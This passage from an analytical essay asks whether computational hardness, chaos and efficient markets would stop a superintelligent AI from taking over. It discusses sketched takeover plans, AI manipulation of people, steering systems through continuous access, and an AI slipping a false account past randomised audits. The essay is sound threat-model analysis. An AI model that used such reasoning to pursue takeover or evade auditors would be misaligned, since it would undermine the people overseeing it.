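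Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, got a similar result from a weaker condition. They require only that some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is. If that probability is one in five, at least one of 21 guesses in a row will be right 99% of the time. The planner doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep a compact record of the probabilities instead of the whole history.

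Neither method is practical, because the constants in the exponents are large. The running times also depend on the number of states, and a world with just 100 yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ states. So the results help a planner only if its model is small. They do show that the hardness comes largely from planning without seeing the state of the world clearly, and a planner can often improve what it sees. Golowich and colleagues note that people usually can't change how a system behaves but can often install better sensors.

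### Computational irreducibility

Someone who invests 100 dollars at 3% interest can use a formula to work out the balance in year 500 without calculating the 499 years before it. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the fastest way to find its outcome is to run it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist, introduced the term in the 1980s. One of his examples is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody has found a substantially faster way to get the colour of the middle cell after a million steps than to run all million, or proved that no faster way exists. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling the question.

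If human affairs were irreducible, a planner could learn exactly what people would do only by simulating them in full or waiting to see. Raye thinks history, turbulence and ecology are all irreducible, and that the best anyone can do is record them fact by fact. The argument rests on Gregory Chaitin's result that almost all strings of digits have no description shorter than themselves. That is true of strings picked at random, but records of the world aren't random. Ordinary software can shrink an English text, for example, to about a third of its size.

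Irreducibility also concerns exact outcomes. Engineers can't predict every eddy in a water main, but they can predict the pressure loss along it well enough to choose a pump. Raye expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge, and doesn't conclude that superintelligence would be weak.

### The sceptics' examples

In an essay that Gwern quotes at length, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam took his main example from computational chemistry. Chemists have been simulating molecules since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did then, yet the work is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need an amount of computation that grows with the square of the molecule's size. Naam suggested that designing intelligence might be similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the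 intelligence being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as that team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

Gwern replies that the AI could match itself with almost no effort by making a copy. He also objects that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed, when an AI facing diminishing returns could get more. The copying point seems to refute the 70% figure, but not the general idea that each improvement might take more resources than the last. Either way, Naam was arguing against runaway self-improvement, which a takeover doesn't obviously require.

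A computational physicist made a more detailed case in 2023, using the band gap. This is the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. Physicists know the equation that governs it, the Schrödinger equation, but they can't solve it exactly for most materials. The difficulty is that the electrons all affect one another, so the solution needs a value for every combination of positions of all the electrons. If a computer divides each of the three dimensions of space into K points, N electrons require

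K × K × K, multiplied together N times = K³ᴺ values.

With K = 10, one electron needs a thousand values, two need a million and ten need 10³⁰. At one byte per value, the values for ten electrons would fill two fifths of the memory of Lloyd's ultimate laptop, and those for eleven would not fit. The 28 electrons in one unit of table salt need 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

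Physicists therefore use approximations. The usual approach replaces all those combinations with the density of electrons at each point in space. The simplest version, LDA, treats the electrons as if they were in a uniform soup, and its cost grows as N³. A more accurate method, GW, costs N⁴. If LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a given supercomputer and GW takes 100 minutes, the times grow as follows:

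| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, so a problem can be in P and still take too long to solve. They are also inaccurate. LDA is often wrong by a factor of two, and even the full version of GW has been off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The physicist concluded that nobody can currently guarantee a calculation of an arbitrary material's band gap to within 1%. He thought that readers who expected a superintelligence to find a better approximation had no grounds for confidence, because the accuracy possible with a given amount of computing is set by mathematics and doesn't depend on intelligence.

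This is a convincing account of the calculation, but it is less convincing as a limit on what people or AIs can do with semiconductors, because engineers built the whole industry without being able to do the calculation. They make a sample and measure it instead. Physicists also use rough calculations to discard most of a long list of candidate materials, and a method that is off by 10% is good enough for that. They then apply slower methods to the rest and make only the few that pass.

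The same physicist then examined a takeover plan that Yudkowsky had once sketched, a chain of steps that mostly depended on new technology working almost the first time. He guessed that one step was easy and most of the others were intractable without experiments, and he put the chance that at least one was intractable above 99%. He acknowledged that these were guesses and that they didn't show world domination in general to be out of reach. One impossible step would rule out that plan, but an AI could choose a different one. He replied that "the AI would think of something else" can be used to defend any plan, however absurd, so people who believe in a workable plan should have to show one. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who is sure that takeover is possible. But he didn't conclude that no AI could plan a takeover, and a sceptic who wanted to would have to rule out the other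 plans too.

Keith Adams wants the discussion to move from intelligence to the hardness of problems. In his essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published by the investment firm Pebblebed, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, whereas theorems about hard problems apply to every possible solver. Cryptographers already protect secrets by making attackers solve a hard problem, and Adams suggests building barriers around AIs the same way.

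This does not establish his other claim, that everyday hard problems will limit AIs as they limit people. Cryptographers take care to generate instances that are nearly always hard, since a cipher that was hard to break only in the worst case would be useless. Nobody designed everyday problems to be hard, and many have patterns that a solver can exploit.

### Gwern's replies

Gwern reconstructs the sceptics' case as a series of premises. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to computationally hard classes, so agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others. This brings it only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks nearly every premise is doubtful or false.

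His best evidence is about typical cases. The courier's routing problem, which mathematicians call the travelling salesman problem, is the textbook example of a hard problem. Yet researchers have found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it the shortest, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible. Planning shows the same pattern. Jussi Rintanen reported in 2012 that his program had solved a satellite-scheduling problem with 5,185 state variables and 989,250 possible actions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate it into logical form. If each variable is a yes-or-no condition, that problem has around 10¹⁵⁶⁰ states. But it was a benchmark, much tidier than politics, with fixed rules and no hidden information.

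Gwern's point about approximation is right for many problems but not all. If a detour is never shorter than the direct road, a method from 1976 guarantees a round trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. Lusena and colleagues showed that a similar guarantee is unlikely for general POMDPs. But a planner can still find good plans without a guarantee, and human planners have never had one. A better objection, from a comment under *10 quick takes about AGI*, is that approximations add uncertainty, which accumulates. How much this hurts depends on how often the planner can check its results against the world.

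The argument from constant factors seems weaker to me than Gwern suggests, at least for truly exponential problems. A computer a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many electrons with LDA, but only one more electron with the exact method and ten grid points per dimension. Speed is a large advantage only after somebody has found a method that isn't exponential, so the replies about typical cases and approximation matter most.

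A planner can also change the problem. Warehouse robots don't need to see as well as people because their owners put barcodes on the floor. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. An AI that couldn't predict how a committee would vote might look for a plan in which the vote didn't matter.

The later premises are about consequences, which complexity theory doesn't cover. Gwern's example is chess, which is also a hard problem in its general form. Based on 2016 ratings, the program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, even though neither player is close to perfect. A small edge on each move becomes a large edge over a game, and a larger one over a match. However, chess turns small edges into victory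 unusually reliably, and it's unclear how many real conflicts are like it.

Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who states the main objection simply. If P and NP are different, this limits human brains as well as machines. Robots that wanted to take over the world wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly. They would need heuristics (rules of thumb) that were imperfect but better than the ones people got from evolution. I think this is correct, so no complexity theorem alone can support premise 4. A sceptic would have to show both that the particular problems in a takeover are hard and that rough answers to them wouldn't be good enough against human opponents, and nobody has shown either.

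### AlphaFold as a test case

Both sides use protein folding as evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Finding the best one is NP-hard in some simplified mathematical models. Naam used folding as an example of exponential difficulty. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve the problem without planet-sized supercomputers.

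AlphaFold 2 largely solved the practical problem in 2020. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 in that year's CASP, a contest to predict newly measured structures that the organisers hold back. People in the field regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 draws on the roughly 170,000 known structures in its training data instead of simulating the folding. It also compares each new protein with related ones from other species, because parts that touch each other tend to evolve together. The theorems cover all possible chains, but the proteins in living things are a relatively easy subset because natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably.

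Its successor, AlphaFold 3, came out in 2024 and also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, though less accurately. In its developers' main test with drug-like molecules, it placed about 76% of them within two ångströms (about the width of an atom) of their measured positions. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested it and similar programs in 2025 and found that the programs did much worse on combinations unlike those in their training data. None of these programs solves folding in general, and biologists still check important predictions by experiment.

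The physicist who wrote about band gaps argued that AlphaFold's success shows that one problem was easier than people thought, and gives no reason to expect a problem in another field to be equally easy. For band gaps, the physicist added, machine learning mostly trains on the results of existing approximations, so it produces the same errors faster. This is a fair point, so AlphaFold doesn't prove that an AI could calculate whatever it liked. But the point also undermines the sceptics' method, because people knew that the exact problem was intractable and still knew very little about whether a good enough answer was within reach. Before 2020, someone could have used the exponential number of shapes a protein can take to argue that accurate prediction was out of reach, and the argument would have looked as good as the one about band gaps does now.

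### What stays closed

Some problems do seem impossible for anyone to solve in practice. The clearest example is breaking a sound cipher by trying every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At one key per operation, Colossus 2 would need about five billion years to try them all. Lloyd's ultimate laptop could do it in less than a trillionth of a second, but with a 256-bit key even the laptop would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years. A large quantum computer would roughly halve the effective length of such keys. It would weaken some older systems for exchanging keys far more, which is why governments and companies are replacing them.

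None of this has been fully proved, since a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, its author expects that some ciphers will resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect anyone. Gwern gives a practical reason for the doubt. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe how the US National Security Agency has obtained encrypted information by intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, getting keys by legal order, and tapping the private cables that carried unencrypted data between data centres. A takeover plan that required guessing a 256-bit key would certainly fail, but a plan could instead use methods like these, which spies have relied on for decades.

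## Chaos and how far ahead anyone can predict

Buying more compute or finding a good approximation to a hard problem doesn't help a planner much in predicting a chaotic system, because small errors in its knowledge of the present grow exponentially. A faster computer doesn't make that knowledge more precise.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance ε₀ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is about

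ε(t) = ε₀ × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to become e times as large. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, setting ε(T) = Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε₀)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, instruments that are ten times as precise extend the horizon by 3.3 days, a thousandfold improvement extends it by 10 days, and a millionfold improvement by 20. Compute doesn't appear in the formula, though a planner needs enough of it to run the model, and more can help turn raw measurements into a better estimate of the present. Beyond that, even an infinitely fast computer wouldn't extend the horizon.

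### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with a simplified pinball table. Three discs of radius R stand in a triangle, with gaps of length L between them. There is no friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose the player's aim is off sideways by a small distance db. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits it where the surface is tilted by a slightly different angle, dθ. The two errors are related by db = R cos θ dθ, where θ is the angle between the ball's path and the line at right angles to the surface. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is wrong by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is off course by at least 2L dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

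new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error.

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the disc could miss it completely. To get one more bounce right, the player has to aim at least five times as precisely.

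| Error in the launch | Bounces until the error reaches about 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6 |
| 10⁻⁹ metres | 10 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

The calculation itself is school geometry, and a Commodore 64 could do all 12 bounces in a few seconds.

AI Impacts argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would stop anyone from aiming more precisely than the width of an atom, because the ball's velocity becomes less certain as its position becomes more certain. That seems wrong for an object this heavy. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, the last row of the table. A bigger obstacle is that the ball and the discs are made of vibrating atoms, so each bounce adds a new error. But the mistake barely weakens the argument, since even ten million times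 the precision would let someone predict only ten more bounces.

### Chaos in the brain

In an essay on superintelligence and omniscience, part of the same investigation as the pinball calculation, Heninger and Johnson argue that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. They are responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant and could therefore calculate the whole future.

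AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos limits predictions of people too. It reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs all behave chaotically in some conditions, typically with a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most exact copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. For the Earth's mantle, it suggests a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit anyone's plans.

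If so, an AI couldn't rehearse a conversation on a simulated copy of someone to find the words that work. AI Impacts also thinks it less likely that an AI could design an image or a sentence to trigger one precise response. It dismisses, surely rightly, stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, having foreseen the long chain of events that leads from there to catastrophe.

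The argument about manipulation is weaker. A Lyapunov time measures how fast the smallest errors grow, but they may never grow large enough to matter. Forecasters can predict a large weather system much further ahead than the individual thunderstorms within it. Similarly, a person's behaviour could be predictable even when the exact timing of a neuron's signals is not. People reliably answer to their names and turn up for work, even if their neurons are chaotic. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, and says it hasn't yet made the obvious check of how well the most skilled human brainwashers do. A manipulator also rarely needs to know exactly how one person will respond. For example, a fraudster who sends the same email to a million people only needs a rough idea of how many will reply.

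Heninger and Johnson concede that, as in that example, the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact course is not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Madrid at noon on a particular day next July, but it will probably be hot. They add that predicting the statistics doesn't always work, because they can drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several patterns depending on how it started.

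AI Impacts does not share the sceptics' conclusion either. Barak and Edelman claim that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, which AI Impacts considers unlikely. It thinks chaos makes extra intelligence less valuable, but not nearly worthless.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best test case, because meteorologists have checked their forecasts against the actual weather every day for decades. The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted, about two weeks, goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

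Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the limit with a much finer model in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran ten forecasts from each of six starting dates, varying the starting conditions by only a tenth of the real uncertainty at the time. After 15 days, the forecasts from one date differed from each other almost as much as random days from that time of year. One of them showed northern Europe slightly warmer than normal on a day when most of it was actually more than 5°C colder than normal. They put the practical horizon at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier, and estimated that making the starting conditions ten times as accurate would add at most 5 more days. In the formula above, that gain corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half. Other meteorologists disputed the method, as *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability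 Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) records.

The atmosphere may have a limit on prediction that better measurements can't remove, whereas the formula allows an unlimited horizon given unlimited precision. In 1969 Edward Lorenz showed, with a simple model of turbulence, that errors can grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium-sized eddies to the largest, two days to reach the medium-sized ones from eddies half as big, one day for the step before that, and so on. The total, 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, never exceeds eight days, however small the eddies that instruments can measure. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect.

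### Forecasts got cheaper

A traditional forecasting model calculates how the air will move by solving physical equations on a supercomputer. Since about 2023, neural networks such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather have competed with these models. The networks learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the next 6 to 24 hours, and forecasters feed each prediction back in to predict further ahead.

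The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts. This version runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system but still depends on physics-based methods to work out the starting conditions (ECMWF, 2025).

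The exact size of the saving is uncertain. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) says that a learned model makes a 10-day forecast in seconds to minutes on one chip, but that part of the difference in speed is due to the chip. Two physical models ran about six times as fast when programmers moved them to GPUs. An estimate in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) that includes the energy for training puts the saving over a year at between 21 and 1,273 times. The quality of the learned models' forecasts is also disputed. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), the European centre's physical model was substantially better than AIFS at every range studied when the comparison used raw sets of forecasts, but statistical correction removed much of the difference.

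Even a 21-fold saving in computing is a problem for premise 4, that a good enough model takes too much computing. Sceptics' estimates have also been badly wrong before. Before learned models worked, one estimate was that forecasting the weather from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. It assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, but neural networks don't work that way.

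Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned models do well partly because their training data leave out detail. They trained networks on an artificial system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times as accurately as networks that saw everything at short intervals, because errors had no quick way to grow without the fast variables. They also compared versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2. Part of that difference may come from feeding the model its own output 24 times as often, but the results from the artificial system also support the paper's argument.

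Extra detail made the useful predictions worse here, which is evidence against premise 3, that a planner needs a detailed world model. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the missing detail may be one reason learned models struggle with unprecedented extreme weather. A takeover would also be unprecedented, so an AI that used a learned model to plan one might have the same trouble.

### The horizon hardly moved

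Forecasts now take far less computing, but their useful range has stayed about the same. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a range of 9.1 days for their learned model, compared with the roughly 10 days that Zhang and colleagues found for the best physical model using the same measure.

The main challenge to the two-week limit is Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran GraphCast, compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by an average of 86%. On 61 dates for which they made longer adjustments, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. They argued that no starting conditions should have produced such forecasts if the atmosphere really became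 unpredictable after two weeks.

A real forecaster couldn't do this, because the adjustments used weather that hadn't happened yet when the forecast began. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such starting conditions in real time. The adjustments seem to have corrected GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the starting conditions, because at four days they cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

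Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened the claim further. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. In another test, they kept a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With only those changes, GraphCast's error fell by 31% instead of 79%. They now doubt that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because it may partly reflect overfitting. With 10.8 million numbers to adjust and the actual weather already known, a good match is weak evidence about the atmosphere.

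Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth have proposed a far longer limit of 129 days, give or take a week, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather*. But they assumed that the forecaster knows the state of the atmosphere and the laws that govern it perfectly, so that the randomness of incoming sunlight is the only source of uncertainty. Their limit applies to Laplace's intelligence, so it doesn't help a planner that relies on real instruments.

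Forecasters have made some progress beyond two weeks by predicting less detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather and ignore the fine detail. It roughly matched the European centre's physical model, and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Another group, led by researchers at Microsoft, MIT and the University of Toronto, uses AI to correct the errors of existing models. According to CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks*, this doubled the forecasts' improvement over simply using historical averages, though Alto Adige's *Con l'IA possibili le previsioni meteo fino a 6 settimane* reported it as a doubling of accuracy. Judah Cohen, one of the researchers, called the accuracy "modest". The method can suggest that a week will be colder than usual, but not that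 it will snow on a particular day.

Running the ordinary learned models for longer doesn't help. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

### Steering instead of predicting

Critics say that arguments from chaos prove too much, because if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. Farmers don't know in April whether it will rain in August, but they still bring in harvests by building barns and planting more than one crop. AI Impacts raises the same objection to its own example, pinball, which some people play much better than others. It answers that professionals mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. They catch it on a flipper, aim carefully, and send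 it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper.

Chaos sets the same limit on prediction for people and AIs, but it would hold an AI to roughly the human level only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and nobody has shown that they have. The learned weather models suggest otherwise, since they used records that meteorologists already had to find patterns good enough to rival decades of work on physical models.

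Sensitivity to small errors also means sensitivity to small pushes, so someone who can keep intervening may be able to control a system that nobody can predict. Suppose a camera over the pinball table locates the ball to within 0.01 millimetres and a magnet can nudge it after each bounce. One measurement is enough to predict only about five bounces. But the error grows to only about 0.05 millimetres by the next disc, where the camera can measure again and the magnet can correct the ball's path. Repeating this could keep the ball between the discs indefinitely. At a metre per second, the ball crosses each gap in 50 milliseconds, so the camera, computer and magnet must all act within that time. Low latency therefore matters more than computing power. Some unstable systems can be controlled without measuring or predicting their motion at all. For example, a double pendulum stands upright if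 its pivot vibrates fast enough.

Steering only works with continuous access. If the camera fails for a quarter of a second, the ball is lost. AI Impacts makes the same point about weather, which people can influence by seeding clouds but would have to correct every day to keep under control. An AI that could send only one message before its owners shut it down couldn't steer anything. An AI that already ran a company's daily business would have many chances to measure and correct. But it would still need to know how people respond to its actions, and nobody has equations for that as good as the ones for pinball.

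Unlike a pinball, people can also resist being pushed. If they notice a small push soon enough, they can cancel it even if they are much less clever than whoever made it. They can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. For example, if an auditor picks one account in 20 at random each month, an AI can predict only the odds that a given account will be inspected. A single false account would have a 54% chance of escaping inspection for a year, but less than a 5% chance of escaping for five years. This defence fails if the auditor can't recognise a false account.

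## Markets and other contests against rivals who also compute

Unlike the weather, rivals react to forecasts of what they will do. Hotz, writing as geohot, based his case against a takeover largely on this difference. His main example was a plan to own the economy by predicting the stock market. Someone would train a huge model on all past share prices, borrow heavily to bet on its predictions, and become a billionaire within a week. They would then spend the profits on more chips to predict even better. Hotz pointed out that hedge funds already try this, and most of the people who work at them aren't billionaires.

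Share prices depend on what other traders and their computers do, so a model of the market has to include them. A Go program doesn't have this problem, because the board is far too small to contain a computer. Hotz concluded that modelling the market would work only for someone with more compute than the whole market, and he thought the rest of the world was similar. If he is right, a bigger data centre wouldn't help an AI when everyone else builds one too.

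### Why prices are hard to beat

The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information. In the weak form, that information is past prices; in the semi-strong form, it is all public information; and in the strong form, it includes private information as well. If even the weak form is true, a model trained only on past prices could not beat the market. Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, cites a survey of nearly 650 finance professors, most of whom thought the US stock market was efficient in the weak sense, while 8% generally disagreed.

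If some traders can tell that a 100-dollar share will be worth 110 dollars tomorrow, they buy it, which pushes the price up until there is nothing left to gain. Market patterns tend to weaken after researchers publish them for the same reason.

But prices can't be perfectly efficient, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything it could reveal, nobody would pay for it. Prices would then stop reflecting that information. So prices have to stay wrong by enough to cover the cost of the research that corrects them.

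This weakens Hotz's claim about compute. A trader only has to find some mispriced shares at lower cost than the traders who would otherwise correct the prices, not outcompute the whole market. Many firms also run similar analyses of the same data, so the market doesn't pool its computers into one large brain.

Maymin argues that unless P = NP, some profitable patterns in market prices remain undiscovered. On each past day, a trader could have bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stayed out, so there are 3ⁿ possible trading records over n days, or about 10¹¹⁹ for a year of 250 trading days. Checking whether a single record made money takes one pass through the prices, but checking every record is impossible. One of the records is always perfect in hindsight, so Maymin considers only strategies that apply a fixed rule to the most recent prices. As price histories grow, he argues, the possible patterns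 outnumber those that all investors together can check.

A large number of strategies doesn't by itself make it hard to find the best one. Suppose a trading rule specifies whether to buy after each possible pattern of rises and falls over the last ten days. There are 1,024 patterns and about 10³⁰⁸ rules, but a program can find the rule that would have earned the most by scoring each pattern separately, in one pass through the data. The hardness in Maymin's proof must therefore come from its further technical assumptions, and it isn't clear that real markets satisfy them. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) builds on Maymin's result to argue that no market can be both efficient and competitive, so the same doubt applies to it.

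Even if Maymin is right, his result doesn't help the sceptic much. When a search is too hard for anyone to finish, whoever searches a little better than the rest can still make money.

### A small edge, repeated many times

The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm that trades by computer, is the best-known example of a lasting edge. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, the fund earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. The firm had around 300 employees and can't have owned most of Wall Street's computers, so an edge can last for decades without a majority of the compute.

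But the fund didn't take over the economy. Renaissance kept it at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because larger trades would have moved prices against it. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $250 trillion in 20 years, more than all the world's listed shares are worth.

An edge like this can come from forecasts that are barely better than guesses. A rule that the investment researcher Richard Grinold published in 1989 shows how:

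information ratio = correlation between forecast and outcome × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is a trader's average yearly gain over a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that gain. If the correlation between the trader's forecasts and the outcomes is 0.02, the trader predicts the direction correctly about 50.6% of the time. With 10,000 independent bets a year, the information ratio is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, and the trader does worse than the benchmark in only about one year in 44.

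Real bets are rarely independent, though. Shares rise and fall together, one model's forecasts share the same mistakes, and rival funds often own the same shares. In August 2007, several quantitative funds lost heavily within days, apparently because they were all selling similar holdings. If each pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, then N bets are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, the 10,000 bets are worth 99, the information ratio falls to 0.2, and the trader does worse than the benchmark in 42% of years. More bets of the same kind would hardly help, because the total can never be worth more than 100 independent ones.

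A takeover plan would probably consist of a few large, connected bets rather than 10,000 small, separate ones, so an AI that predicted only as well as a successful fund would gain very little from its predictions. It would need a much bigger advantage on the important steps, or it would have to rely on many small attempts that could each fail without ruining the whole plan.

### Language models as traders

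Since late 2025, several groups have let language models trade in live markets. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the results of the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covers four later contests. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports a test in Hong Kong on currencies, a share index and precious metals. The largest record, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), covers thousands of accounts that users funded with their own money.

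| Test | Market and period | Traders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Cryptocurrencies, ending 3 November 2025 | 6 models with $10,000 each | 2 made money; total down 30% |
| Alpha Arena, later contests | US technology shares, two weeks | 8 models in 4 contests | 6 of 32 results were profits; total down about a third |
| HKU Business School | Mostly currencies, six weeks from April 2026 | 10 models with $100,000 each | From +9.9% to −15.1% |
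| DX Terminal Pro | 12 joke cryptocurrencies, 21 days in February and March 2026 | 3,505 accounts running one model | No skill at predicting price movements |

The trading was live, so none of these models could have read the answers beforehand. But the contests were too short to separate skill from luck, and nobody can rerun the same two weeks to see whether the winner would win again. The rankings also had little to do with general ability. Both HKU Business School and *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a live test on US shares and prediction markets, found that the models with the best scores on other tests weren't the best traders.

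Tests on past data can cover longer periods and repeat each run, but the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily have been chance.

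News can also leak future information into a test of a trading rule. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, it counted evening headlines as known at that afternoon's close, so the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. With the correct publication times, and trades at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

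Many published results don't deal with these problems. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) checked 75 papers that tested language models as traders. Half of the papers deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of those did nothing to control for it. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a reported gain of 23% on Microsoft shares that became a loss of 22% when others included costs and used slightly different dates.

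In Wang's own, more careful test, six small and mid-sized models traded shares in 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026, in 91 runs that included trading costs. Many runs hid the companies' names and the dates. In 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 12.1%. In the falling market of 2022, the models lost less than the index, but mainly because they held a lot of cash.

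Wang then calculated each run's alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the market and common investing styles would have earned. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models' trades did about as well as trades in random shares from the same sector. Memory can't explain these results, because remembering the past would have made the models look better. One unlucky run can't explain them either, because they cover 91 runs. Luck still mattered a lot, and two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

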